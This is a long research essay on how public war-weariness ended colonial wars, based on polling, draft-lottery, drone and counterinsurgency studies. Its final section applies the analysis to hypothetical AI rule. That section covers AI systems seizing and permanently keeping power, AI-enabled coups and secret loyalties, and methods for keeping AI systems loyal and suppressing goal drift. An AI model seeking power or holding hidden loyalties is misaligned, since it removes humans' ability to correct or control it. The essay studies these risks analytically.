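The blogger Bruce Miller (2007), in *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, objects that total casualties can only go up, so they rise with the length of the war, and anything else that builds up over time might produce the same curve. Gartner and Segura, in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, reexamined Mueller's data and found that recent losses also matter, especially when they are accelerating. A cumulative total misses this because, late in a war, it is almost the same after a bad month as after a quiet one.

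The effect of casualties on support also depends greatly on what people think the war is for. In early 1944, when the United States had already lost far more men than it later lost in Korea, only 14 per cent of Americans expected that they would come to see entering the Second World War as a mistake. In a Cato Institute comparison of later American wars, support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell below half after some 19,000 battle deaths, but support for the Iraq war did so after about 1,500. The article attributes this to Americans placing a lower value on the stakes in Iraq. This fits the theory of unequal stakes, but the argument is partly circular in the way Merom warned about, because the evidence for what people thought was at stake is partly how quickly they gave up.

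### Losses or losing?

Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver dispute the usual view of public opinion, writing that "the public is defeat-phobic, not casualty-phobic" in a book quoted by History News Network. With Jason Reifler, they tested this on the Iraq war in *Success Matters* (2005/06). They compared deaths with President Bush's approval ratings in three phases of the war, and surveyed people on how many deaths they would accept. Deaths lowered Bush's approval during the first year of occupation, but not during the invasion or after the Americans formally handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004. In the surveys, people tolerated more deaths if they thought the war was right and, above all, if they thought it would succeed.

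The published letter *Casualties and Polls* calls the division into three phases artificial. This is a serious complaint, because the finding that casualties sometimes do not matter depends on where the phases begin and end. The surveys have a different weakness, since people who support a war may convince themselves it will be won, making their optimism a result of their support rather than its cause.

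Sidman and Norpoth (2012) examined rare polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars that had asked about the chances of winning. They found some evidence that the prospect of victory affected support for those wars too.

But better news from the front does not seem to restore public support for a war. During the American "surge" of extra troops in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, the share of Americans who thought their side was winning rose from 21 to 37 per cent, but support for the war did not change. In France in January 1958, after the army had won the Battle of Algiers, 29 per cent thought the situation in Algeria had improved and 11 per cent thought it had got worse. Support for talks with the rebel leaders nevertheless rose from 45 per cent in September 1957 to 56 per cent in January, although the January question mentioned a ceasefire, which probably made talks sound more attractive.

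Hope of success may therefore slow the loss of support without reversing it. Success is also hard to define in a colonial war, as the French found in Algeria.

### What the draft lottery did

Conscription is hard to study with ordinary polls, because the people most exposed to it differ from everyone else. In the United States, young people supported both the Korean and the Vietnam wars more than their elders did. According to Miller, Mueller's 1973 book found no significant link between opposition and the risk that a respondent or a close relative would be drafted. These findings don't refute Merom's view that the draft turns educated families against small wars, because the young might have supported the wars even more without a draft.

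The Vietnam draft lottery avoids this problem. In December 1969 officials drew birthdays at random, and men whose birthdays were drawn early received low numbers and were first in line to be drafted. *Caught in the Draft* (2011), by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, uses a study that interviewed high-school seniors in 1965 and again in 1973. It focuses on men who had taken college-preparatory courses, many of whom had been safe from the draft before the lottery because students could defer their service. Since chance decided the numbers, any later difference between men with low and high numbers should be an effect of the lottery.

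Men with low draft lottery numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic. Military service did not account for the difference, so the threat of being drafted was enough to cause it. Some of the difference remained when the researchers interviewed the men again in the 1990s.

The draft lottery provides the best evidence for Merom's mechanism, and that evidence comes from the group he considers decisive. But the lottery compares men in danger with men who had just learned they were safe, so some of the difference may come from the second group relaxing. It also doesn't show how the whole country would have felt about the same war without a draft.

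Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky tested how conscription affects support for war in a survey experiment, *Drafting Support for War* (2011). They described a possible war to Americans and varied whether the army would fight it with conscripts or volunteers. Conscription lowered support across several versions of the experiment, although some theorists had expected it to raise support by signalling that the war was important. Horowitz and Levendusky attribute the drop mainly to self-interest.

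Other things being equal, conscription reduces support for war. Ending it removes one source of opposition, but people can also object to a war that nobody in their family has to fight. France sent no conscripts to Indochina and still left. Americans turned against the Iraq war after far fewer deaths than in Korea or Vietnam, even though the army in Iraq consisted entirely of volunteers and reservists.

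### Drones and autonomous weapons

Armed drones remove much more of the risk, since the pilot may be thousands of miles away. If a side is restrained mainly by its own losses, drones should remove most of that restraint. Mueller's later work, *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000), gives some reason to expect this. He concludes that Americans are extremely sensitive to their own casualties but "remarkably insensitive" to those of foreigners, including innocent civilians.

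For *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran a series of survey experiments in which Americans read about a possible military operation. The researchers varied the means of attack, the operation's purpose and other details. Respondents were more willing to back drone strikes than an operation with ground troops, but the effect was not uniform, and they still cared about the attack's purpose.

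Americans also care about the law, at least when somebody raises it. In another experiment, Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace (2016) gave them different criticisms of drone strikes. Arguments that the strikes broke international law reduced support, whereas arguments that the strikes were ineffective made little difference. Moral objections of the kind French intellectuals raised in 1960 can therefore persist even when the attacker has no casualties, although Merom doubts that they can stop a war on their own.

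Research on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time, has mostly measured whether people accept the weapons, not whether they would accept more war. Horowitz found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that American opposition shrinks when respondents learn that the weapons would protect American soldiers. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024) that opposition also depends heavily on whether people believe the weapons make more mistakes than human operators. Neither result suggests a fixed moral objection, and opposition may well fade as the weapons improve.

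All these experiments are limited as evidence about imperial will because they measure how people react to a description of a hypothetical operation, usually within minutes of reading it. War-weariness takes years to develop, and no experiment has followed respondents through a long war without casualties. The closest real case is the American drone campaign in Pakistan, which began in 2004 and lasted more than a decade. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about drone strikes against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, 56 per cent approved in 2013 and 58 per cent in 2015, which shows no sign of weariness. But the United States was not trying to govern anyone in Pakistan, and drone strikes cannot collect taxes or run courts. An imperial power would also have to automate its police and clerical work before its home public could forget about the colony altogether.

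### From opinion to withdrawal

Nearly all of this research also concerns Americans, whose recent wars have rarely threatened them at home. Little of it covers dictatorships such as Salazar's Portugal.

A democratic government can ignore public opinion for a long time. RAND (2004) found that a lack of majority support had not hindered American presidents from undertaking military operations. Support for the Vietnam war fell to a low of 28 per cent in May 1971, and the last American combat troops left more than a year later. Barack Obama, elected partly because he had opposed the Iraq war, withdrew from Iraq roughly on his predecessor's timetable and left the war in Afghanistan to his successor.

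Casualties can still affect policy through politicians. Schorpp and Finocchiaro (2017), in *Wars can strengthen U.S. presidents' policy gains in Congress*, found that war gives a president an advantage over Congress at first, but that as casualties rise the public begins to blame him, and members of Congress can then oppose him at less political risk. This resembles Mack's account of how a war's opponents gain influence.

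Falling support may matter most once a leader has decided to withdraw. The Cato Institute article argues that it makes the public more willing to accept withdrawal, even a humiliating one. Americans accepted the collapse of South Vietnam in 1975 and of the Afghan government in 2021, and few wanted to send troops back. French voters also left de Gaulle free to withdraw from Algeria. In March 1962, 78 per cent said they would accept whatever Algerians decided about their future, although more people thought the Évian agreement was bad for the settlers than good for them.

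## Comparisons across many wars and with rulers who had no home to return to

If voters are the main reason strong countries abandon small wars, dictatorships should win such wars more often than democracies. Polls taken mostly in the United States can't test this, so political scientists have compared large numbers of wars fought by both kinds of government.

The wars of decolonization took place in a period when stronger sides won less often than before. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), Arreguín-Toft looks at wars in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, even after he had halved its strength to allow for other commitments. The stronger side won 88 per cent of these wars between 1800 and 1849, 80 per cent in the next half-century, 65 per cent between 1900 and 1949, and only 49 per cent between 1950 and 1999. In an earlier article, he uses this trend to argue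 against Mack that if a large gap in power makes the stronger side care less, it should have done so in 1850 as well.

### Why democracies seemed to lose more often

Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, finds two faults in the research that blamed democracy for failures in counterinsurgency. Most of it had studied only democracies, so it could not show whether autocracies did any better. It also did not account for democracies usually choosing to fight as foreign occupiers, while most autocracies faced rebels at home.

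An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose foreign occupiers win 30 per cent of their wars and governments fighting at home win 60 per cent, whatever their political system. Democracies and autocracies each fight 100 wars, but democracies fight 80 of theirs abroad and autocracies only 20. Democracies will then win 36 wars and autocracies 54. Democracy will look like a serious handicap, although it has no effect on the outcomes in this example.

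Researchers can avoid this mistake by matching the wars of democracies with the wars of autocracies that are otherwise most similar, so that they do not compare occupations with rebellions at home. Lyall did this for insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war.

This is strong evidence against the idea that democracies are uniquely bad at such wars, but it doesn't show that voters have no influence. Dictatorships may have weaknesses of their own, such as badly led armies, that cancel out the advantage of not facing an election. Matching also accounts only for differences that researchers have recorded.

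### Foreign occupiers and their machines

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies over the same two centuries, including only guerrilla wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 per cent of those before the First World War and 40 per cent of those after it.

Lyall and Wilson estimate that, other things being equal, being a foreign occupier reduced a government's chance of victory by 59 per cent in wars after 1917. The margin of error is wide, from 27 to 86 per cent, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when they allow for countries with unusually good or bad records. They found no such effect in earlier wars.

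The theory of unequal stakes predicts that occupiers will do worse than governments fighting at home, but it doesn't explain why this should begin in the twentieth century. Lyall and Wilson point to nationalism, which mass literacy and economic development helped to spread. In the earlier example, the colony may have been worth 5 units to its ruler in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while the cost of holding it rose much faster in the twentieth. If so, rulers could have started losing even if they were as determined as before.

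Lyall and Wilson attribute states' declining success against insurgents mainly to mechanization. Nineteenth-century armies bought or took their food from local people, and so learned who was who. Modern armies bring their supplies with them, live on large bases and travel in vehicles. They find it harder to tell guerrillas from civilians, so they punish innocent people and drive them towards the rebels. After 1917, the most mechanized quarter of armies had half the estimated chance of victory of the least mechanized quarter.

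Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–2004. The 101st Air Assault Division had 68 soldiers per vehicle, patrolled mostly on foot and built contacts with tribal leaders. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers per vehicle and mostly stayed inside its vehicles. It learned less from local people and had less success. The two areas also differed in other ways; for example, Saddam Hussein's home town was in the 4th Division's area. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

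If they are right, some governments that appear to have lost the will to fight may have tired of wars that their own armies had prolonged by using poor methods.

Their figures can't show how often this happened, because they classify wars by political result. A government counts as the loser if it concedes nearly everything the rebels wanted, even if its army is ahead. France in Algeria is therefore grouped with governments whose armies collapsed. Statistical analysis of such data can show which governments failed to get their way, but not whether they failed through military defeat or loss of resolve.

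The low success rate also depends on counting compromises as failures. *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2017) finds that guerrilla wars last longer than other civil wars but that governments tend to win them. Rebels do better in conventional civil wars, where armies meet in open battle.

### The wars that never started

*You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* (Getmansky 2013) examines which governments face insurgencies in the first place. Getmansky compares studying only governments that already face one to testing vitamin C only on patients already in hospital with flu. The vitamin might not help those patients, but it may have kept many other people out of hospital. Researchers call this a selection effect, because whatever determines which cases enter the study also affects the result.

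Getmansky's data cover countries with more than a million people from 1950 to 2007, including conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year. Governments that needed the support of a large part of the population to stay in power were about half as likely to face a new insurgency. She thinks this is because such governments provide more public goods, such as roads and schools. Once an insurgency had begun, democracy made no difference to who won. Strong legislatures and courts had no measurable effect on the outbreak or the outcome.

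Some of the evidence applies poorly to empires. Getmansky leaves out foreign interventions such as the American war in Vietnam. Her matching also drops most years of the Soviet Union and all of the United States, which no autocracy resembled closely enough. One of her illustrations pairs Portugal in 1964 with Romania in 1992, which had similar incomes. Portugal faced a new insurgency and Romania didn't, but the insurgency was in Portugal's colony of Mozambique, and Romania had no colonies.

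Her reasoning is still useful here. Britain left Ghana without a war, and France did the same in most of West Africa, so no list of wars includes these withdrawals. If democracies tend to leave early when they doubt their own resolve, the colonial wars they fight will be the ones they care about most. Comparing only those wars would make democracies look more determined than they are. Lyall's result therefore does not rule out that voters affect which wars a government is willing to begin.

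The statistics count against Merom's theory more than Mack's. Defeat is not clearly confined to democracies, so weariness at home cannot be only a matter of voters. In Portugal the officers grew weary, and in Moscow the party leadership did. Any ruler who needs other people to fight, pay or administer may run short of people willing to do so.

### When a territory becomes part of the homeland

An occupying power can withdraw to its own territory, but its citizens may disagree about where that territory ends. Ian Lustick's *Unsettled States, Disputed Lands* (1993) compares Britain in Ireland, France in Algeria, and Israel in the West Bank and Gaza to explain when a state can give up land it has absorbed. Lustick describes two thresholds, according to MERIP's review of the book, *Ian Lustick, Unsettled States, Disputed Lands* (1995).

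The first of Lustick's two thresholds is the regime threshold. A government that wants to leave a territory worries mainly about losing its majority or its coalition partners below this threshold, and more about riots, violence and challenges to the state itself above it. The second is ideological hegemony, the point at which almost all citizens of the central state take it for granted that the territory belongs to them, and serious politicians no longer discuss leaving.

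British politicians could give up Ghana without fearing for the British state. Algeria was above the regime threshold, since the dispute over it brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958 and nearly brought down the Fifth in 1961. But Lustick argues that France tried and failed three times to put Algeria's place in the nation beyond question. In October 1955, a quarter of French respondents to an Ifop poll already wanted a looser tie with Algeria, which fits his argument.

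Ireland shows that even a settled belief can weaken. In the mid-nineteenth century, British politicians and the public abhorred the idea of ending the union with Ireland. By the 1880s Parliament was debating Irish self-government, and in 1922 most of Ireland left the United Kingdom. Lustick's thresholds help explain why this took so long, but they are hard to measure in advance. Placing a territory above the regime threshold only after its loss has caused a crisis comes close to the circular reasoning Merom warned about.

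### Settlers and the people who could abandon them

| Ruling population | Approximate share of all inhabitants | Somewhere else to go | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans in Algeria, 1954 | 10% | France | Paris withdrew in 1962, and most settlers left |
| White Rhodesians, mid-1970s | 4% | South Africa or Britain, for many | Accepted a settlement leading to majority rule in 1979 |
| White South Africans, 1990 | 13% | Nowhere, for most Afrikaners | Negotiated majority rule between 1990 and 1994 |
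| White Americans, 1900 | 88% | Not needed | Native Americans never regained control of the country |
| White Australians, 1901 | Over 95% | Not needed | Aboriginal people never regained control of the country |

The settlers in Algeria had much more to lose than anyone in Paris, and some fought to the end. Early in 1961, diehard officers and settlers founded the Secret Army Organization (OAS), which killed roughly 2,000 people, most of them Muslims. Its members kept bombing and shooting after the March 1962 ceasefire, hoping to wreck the agreement. But the settlers couldn't hold Algeria without the French army, and as French citizens they had the right to live in France, where most of them moved within months.

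Their history supports part of the theory, because the people with the highest stakes held out longest. But it can't show how settlers behave when they are able to rule alone and have nowhere else to live.

White Rhodesians had their own army. Ian Smith's government declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule, after Britain had given up most of its African colonies, and lasted fourteen years. From the end of 1972 it faced a growing guerrilla war. By early 1979 it was calling up men between 50 and 60, according to the encyclopedia article *Conscription in Rhodesia*. Many more black Rhodesians died than whites, but about a thousand of the roughly 250,000 whites were killed, including civilians. That share of the white population was about seven times the share of its population that France lost in Algeria.

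In March 1976 Smith said that he did not believe in black majority rule, not in a thousand years. He accepted it in principle that September. Newly independent Mozambique had closed its border, so Rhodesia depended on South Africa for fuel, ammunition and access to the sea. South Africa wanted better relations with black African states and held back supplies until Smith gave way. South Africa was something like a metropole for Rhodesia, because it could abandon Rhodesia and remain safe, at least for the time being.

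Many white Rhodesian families could also emigrate, although their government had no home country to withdraw to. In 1969 only about two-fifths of whites had been born in Rhodesia. Longer call-ups gave the others more reason to leave, and each departure meant more service for the men who stayed. By 1978 more than a thousand whites were leaving every month. The government advertised for immigrants abroad, but few people wanted to move to a country that would soon conscript them.

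The historian Luise White describes the state's power to command its citizens as uneven at best, and says that even the category of citizen was imprecise. When the government extended conscription to black men, many of the men it called up in 1979 did not report. A small ruling minority was therefore short of both people who wanted to defend the regime and people it could force to do so.

Weariness is only part of the explanation, because Smith's side was also in growing military trouble, with most of the country under martial law by 1979. The agreement signed in London that December made concession less frightening by reserving 20 of the 100 seats in parliament for whites for seven years and protecting landowners from seizure without payment for ten. Even so, about half the white population left within a decade of independence.

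### South Africa gives up what it could not leave

South Africa is a better test. Afrikaners, the descendants of mainly Dutch, German and French settlers who began arriving in the 1650s, made up more than half of the white population, and few had a claim to live anywhere else. Their National Party had governed since 1948. By the late 1980s the government had the region's strongest army and six nuclear bombs, and the guerrillas of the African National Congress (ANC) had never come close to defeating it.

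In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk nevertheless legalised the ANC and released Nelson Mandela, its best-known leader, after 27 years in prison. White voters could have stopped him, but in March 1992 almost 69 per cent of them voted to continue negotiating. The ANC won the first election open to all South Africans in April 1994.

South Africa's white government had held out about thirty years longer than Britain and France did in most of Africa, and it had tortured, killed and imprisoned many opponents. But its costs had risen sharply. A revolt in the black townships began in 1984, and foreign banks refused to renew their loans the next year. Mines and factories depended on black workers, who had formed powerful unions. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood argues that such sustained unrest hurt business owners until many preferred a settlement to the existing order.

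The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe also made the ANC, which had received Soviet support, look less dangerous to whites. They therefore expected to lose less by giving way, even though the ANC had not weakened.

South Africa's National Party government gave up Namibia before it gave up power at home. South Africa had conquered this neighbouring territory from Germany in 1915, and the government was fighting a war there and in Angola. In December 1988 it agreed to let Namibia become independent, more than a year before de Klerk legalised the ANC. The theory of unequal stakes predicts this order, since the government could leave Namibia but not its own country. But the timing may also reflect the heavy fighting in Angola, which had made Namibia unusually expensive to hold, and de Klerk's replacement of P. W. Botha as president in 1989.

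De Klerk opened negotiations before he had firm guarantees, but he got them before he handed over power. The ANC agreed to share government with the main losing parties for up to five years and to protect civil servants' jobs and private property. Most whites kept their homes, farms and savings. South Africa's rulers had nowhere to go, but as in the earlier example, a credible promise that they could stay safely after giving up power gave them less reason to hold on to it.

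Political violence killed some 14,000 people in South Africa between 1990 and 1994, most of them black. But the settler rulers of both Rhodesia and South Africa made a deal after fighting long and hard, so neither case supports the idea that such rulers, with no safe metropole, will always fight until somebody physically defeats them.

### Russia leaves Chechnya and comes back

Russia's leaders could give up Chechnya and remain safe in Moscow. But Chechnya lay inside Russia's recognised borders, and they feared that other regions would also secede. President Yeltsin sent in the army in December 1994. The war was unpopular, more than 5,000 Russian soldiers died, and in August 1996 the rebels recaptured Grozny, the capital. Russia withdrew and put off a decision on Chechnya's status for five years.

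The Russian army returned to Chechnya in October 1999. Chechen fighters had raided the neighbouring region of Dagestan, and bombs in apartment blocks had killed about 300 people in Russian cities. The government blamed Chechens for the bombs, and the new prime minister, Vladimir Putin, gained support by promising to crush the rebels. Many Russians who had thought Chechnya was not worth their sons' lives now saw it as a threat to their own safety. The army took Grozny in early 2000, and Moscow gradually handed much of the fighting to Akhmad Kadyrov, a former rebel, and later to his son Ramzan. Paying local allies let Moscow keep control with far fewer Russian deaths.

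War-weariness can therefore be temporary. France never tried to reconquer Algeria, but Russia had a stronger claim to Chechnya in the eyes of its citizens, and its leaders could present the second war as self-defence. Russia has also faced more than 20 insurgencies in the past century and suppressed the vast majority, according to an article in the American online defence magazine War on the Rocks. The article quotes the political scientist Yuri Zhukov's view that repression works, "but not in moderation". It also reports that authoritarian governments in general have done almost as well as democracies, which suggests that freedom from voters is not a decisive advantage.

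### Where settlers became the majority

Britain lost the will to keep fighting in America. After the surrender at Yorktown, the House of Commons voted in February 1782 against continuing offensive war there. The settlers won independence, but the peoples whose land they had taken did not. Britain had tried in 1763 to limit settlement west of the Appalachian Mountains, and its departure removed that limit. Britain's war-weariness ended British rule but left Native Americans facing the settlers, who had much more at stake than Britain did.

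The 1900 US census counted about 237,000 Native Americans among 76 million people. Disease, war and expulsion had destroyed most of their societies. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* likens Australia's settlers to a superintelligent AI. By 1900, Aboriginal people were less than 3 per cent of Australia's population. The Australian colonies formed a self-governing federation in 1901, so the British government could no longer have reversed settler rule by changing its mind.

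Because these settlers were so numerous, they could fill their own armies, they did not need outside help to keep control, and they mostly wanted Indigenous people's land more than their labour. Native Americans therefore had few ways to hurt them by refusing to cooperate, whereas a strike by black miners could hurt South Africa's rulers badly. The historian Patrick Wolfe made the elimination of native peoples central to his theory of settler colonialism. Khaymaz's *On permanency* describes the theory as suited to Australia and North America before applying it to Algiers. In Algeria the settlers also took land on a huge scale, but they remained a minority and employed large numbers of Algerians on it.

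Indigenous peoples later won important concessions. Native American tribes govern their own reservations, and in 1992 Australia's High Court recognised that Aboriginal land rights could have survived British settlement. But the settlers' descendants still control the states that granted these rights. Majority rule, which ended white power in South Africa, gives those descendants most of the votes in Australia.

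Settlement does not always lead to this result. Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail*, a review of a book by the political scientist Lachlan McNamee, reports his argument that settler colonies do sometimes fail, and that a state's interests may differ from its settlers'. France could send soldiers to Algeria but could not persuade enough French people to live there, and the European share of the population fell from about 14 per cent in 1926 to 10 per cent in 1954 as the Muslim population grew faster.

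Northern Ireland falls between these cases. Protestants, many of them descended from seventeenth-century Scottish and English settlers, were a majority in the six counties that stayed in the United Kingdom when the rest of Ireland left. Even if Britain had tired of the conflict and withdrawn, as Mack expected, about a million people who rejected a united Ireland would still have lived there.

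## Whether AI rulers would have anything that could tire

No AI system has governed a country, so the history of empire applies to AI rule only by analogy. The analogy depends on whether AI rulers would need the kinds of people whose resolve failed in the old empires. These were voters, conscripts, officers, ministers who wanted to spend the money elsewhere, and party leaders who had stopped believing in what they were defending. AI rulers might not need many of them.

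Bales distinguishes two kinds of ruler, and whether they would have anything that could tire may differ between them. The first is a small group of people ruling through obedient AI systems. The second is AI systems, here of roughly human ability, ruling for themselves and pursuing their own goals.

Colonial or AI rule would be worst if it could not end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and of any realistic means of regaining it. People might still be alive and even prosperous. In the colonies, the ruler's weariness was one realistic way to regain influence.

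### The public that pays and the soldiers who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states rely on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that this reliance makes even dictatorships somewhat responsive to what people want. Its main example of a less responsive state is the rentier state, whose income from oil or similar sources lets it tax people lightly and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on the profits could fund governments in the same way.

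A ruler with oil money still depends on some people, however. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but his oil workers went on strike in 1978, and the following February his army declared itself neutral and let the revolution win. AI could reduce this dependence further by replacing the workers and soldiers too.

People who ruled through AI might therefore have no paying public to worry about. The exception would be a country that used AI to govern foreigners, because its own citizens could still object. They would have lost no sons and paid little, so their objections would have to be moral or legal. The experiments on drone strikes suggest that some people would object on those grounds, but perhaps too few to change policy. AI systems that ruled for themselves would have no home public.

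According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers have limited governments in two ways. Together, they can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do, and individually, they can refuse orders. Portuguese officers overthrew their government in a coup, and conscripts in Algeria refused orders when they locked up their officers.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could remove both limits. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Some rebellions succeed because people the regime depends on launch them or let them happen, which could not occur if loyal AI systems had replaced those people. Others succeed even though those people oppose them, but they would have little chance against a strong enough regime.

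The same technology could also help someone seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone planning a coup has always needed many other people to cooperate. They worry about AI systems that obey one leader or have secret loyalties, and about a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and checking them for secret loyalties.

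An AI soldier could refuse an order only if somebody had made it capable of refusing. A group that ruled through AI would have good reason to remove that capability. If AI systems ruled for themselves, their enforcers would be other AI systems, whose obedience would depend on how far they shared the rulers' goals.

### A budget with rival uses

France and Portugal each spent around 3 per cent of GDP on their late empires. Suppose AI control also costs 3 per cent of output at first, and the amount spent stays the same while the economy grows. Each doubling of output then halves the share spent on control, so after *n* doublings it is 3 ÷ 2ⁿ per cent.

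| Doublings of output | Burden if the cost stays fixed | Burden if the cost doubles half as often as output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.53% |

The economy would take about 175 years to double five times if it grew by 2 per cent a year, but only about 13 years at 30 per cent.

The cost of holding a human empire was unlikely to stay fixed. Soldiers' pay tends to rise with incomes at home, so a garrison of the same size takes about the same share of the economy even as the economy grows richer. Resistance also raised the cost, as it did for France after 1946.

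AI control might avoid the first of these problems because computing keeps getting cheaper. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that in 2022, renting eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Running them all year to watch one person would have cost $87,600, nearly seven times the world's output per head. But the price of computing has fallen between six-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest rate, the annual cost would be about $400 after thirty years, or 3 per cent of output per head in 2022. Five doublings of output per head would reduce that share to about 0.1 per cent.

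Prices may not keep falling so quickly, because current chips are approaching physical limits. But a ruler would probably not need a watcher for every person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would mainly have to stop people from acquiring very destructive weapons, building a rival power or escaping into space.

If control took only a tenth of a per cent of output, it would hardly compete with anything else. In January 1968 British ministers had to weigh bases in Asia against free prescriptions and an extra year of school, but a much richer ruler would not face that choice. A ruler that always wanted more would still care about the expense. But it would also have the most to gain from controlling future resources, so it might be the last to cut spending on control.

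### Leaders who age and officials who lose faith

Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian rule. In Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. A regime with freer rivals also has to expose its future leaders to the outside world to avoid falling behind, but what they see there demoralizes them. This fits English's account of how Western books and contacts shaped Gorbachev's advisers.

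Caplan (2010) thinks Gorbachev's generation of leaders "just weren't evil enough" to keep power, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and survived. Econlib's *The Idea Trap* rejects the view that failed policies destroyed the leaders' faith, since the policies had been failing for seventy years. Living standards in the communist countries had never been higher when Gorbachev began his reforms.

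Caplan is right that the Soviet leaders had a choice, but a new Stalin would still have needed people to do the killing. In August 1991 the commanders of the KGB's special forces balked at storming a single building. If machines had done this work, Caplan's alternative history would be easier to believe.

The evidence that succession softens regimes is mixed. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that a stable regime softens because it attracts cautious opportunists, who outnumber the bloodthirsty believers after two generations. But North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and remains one of the harshest dictatorships in the world. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only about four more years, evidently because most lose power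 in some other way first.

People who ruled through AI would still age unless medicine improved greatly. A founder who left the AI systems to his children would have the usual problem of succession. He could avoid it by ordering the systems to carry out his original wishes for ever, but then nobody could correct his mistakes, and after his death the systems would in effect be ruling. AI systems that ruled from the start would not age, and they could keep copies of themselves in many places.

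An AI system's goals might still change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish storing a goal from acting on it. Storing it is easy. If each copy of a record has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage, and an institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance that most are damaged is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000.

But a system that governs has to keep learning, and learning could alter its goals without any copying error. Its goals depend on concepts such as loyalty or democracy, and its understanding of them may shift. Keeping more copies does not prevent this if they all learn the same disturbing fact and draw the same conclusion.

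*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several defences. The institution could often reset its systems to an earlier, tested state, as if the Politburo had been able to replace Chernyaev with a copy of himself from before he had read any Western books. It could also use less experienced copies to supervise more experienced ones. It could put systems through simulated crises and look for signs of doubt in their internal computations. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, brief each differently and compare their answers. If an argument kept turning loyal systems disloyal, it could train a simpler AI to recognize and block that argument.

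Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could in practice eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of the point about storage, and they do not predict whether anyone will build one.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument also supports permanence much better for people ruling through AI than for AI systems ruling on their own. They assume that the builders have learned how to give an AI system a lasting goal. If AI systems had seized power because humans failed at this, the systems might not know how to do it either and could have trouble making successors that shared their goals. The three researchers explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after such a takeover.

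### When the weaker side cannot catch up

Colonized peoples wore down empires partly because they could learn from them. They formed political parties, argued their case at the United Nations and acquired modern weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has imagined a country that could not learn in this way.

Kokotajlo imagines European explorers finding Atlantis in 1500. It is a farming empire with ancient Greek technology, and cliffs protect it from any invasion by sea. Its religion forbids Atlanteans to learn foreign languages or understand European ideas, so they are allowed to fire a gun but not to learn how it works. They buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, servants and managers, whose work keeps improving. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans should expect to lose their power,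 and perhaps their lives, long before then, even though every European arrived on Atlantean terms.

He devised the example to answer people who think humans will stay in charge because AI systems begin as our servants. The example also gives a reason why a takeover might last. The religious ban stands for the possibility that humans could never match AI systems at research, however hard they tried. In the earlier model of a colony, resistance raised the cost of holding the colony each year. If the Atlanteans can never understand their rulers' methods, that cost may not rise at all.

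But a weaker side can sometimes use a weapon it does not understand. The guerrillas in Guinea-Bissau shot down Portuguese aircraft with Soviet missiles they could not have built. They needed a powerful supplier hostile to Portugal. Humans under AI rule might similarly get help from a rival AI system or from a state with its own AI system. The Atlantis example leaves out this possibility because all its Europeans are in effect on the same side.

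Caplan's estimates depend heavily on whether such rivals exist. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25 per cent if only one country remained.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare also thinks outside competition has helped to end totalitarian regimes, along with internal resistance and failed successions. He argues that AI could help a dictator overcome all three. He roughly estimates the chance of permanent totalitarian rule being established in the next century at about 0.3 per cent, by multiplying a 25 per cent chance that technology will make it possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will try it, and a 5 per cent chance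 that they will succeed.

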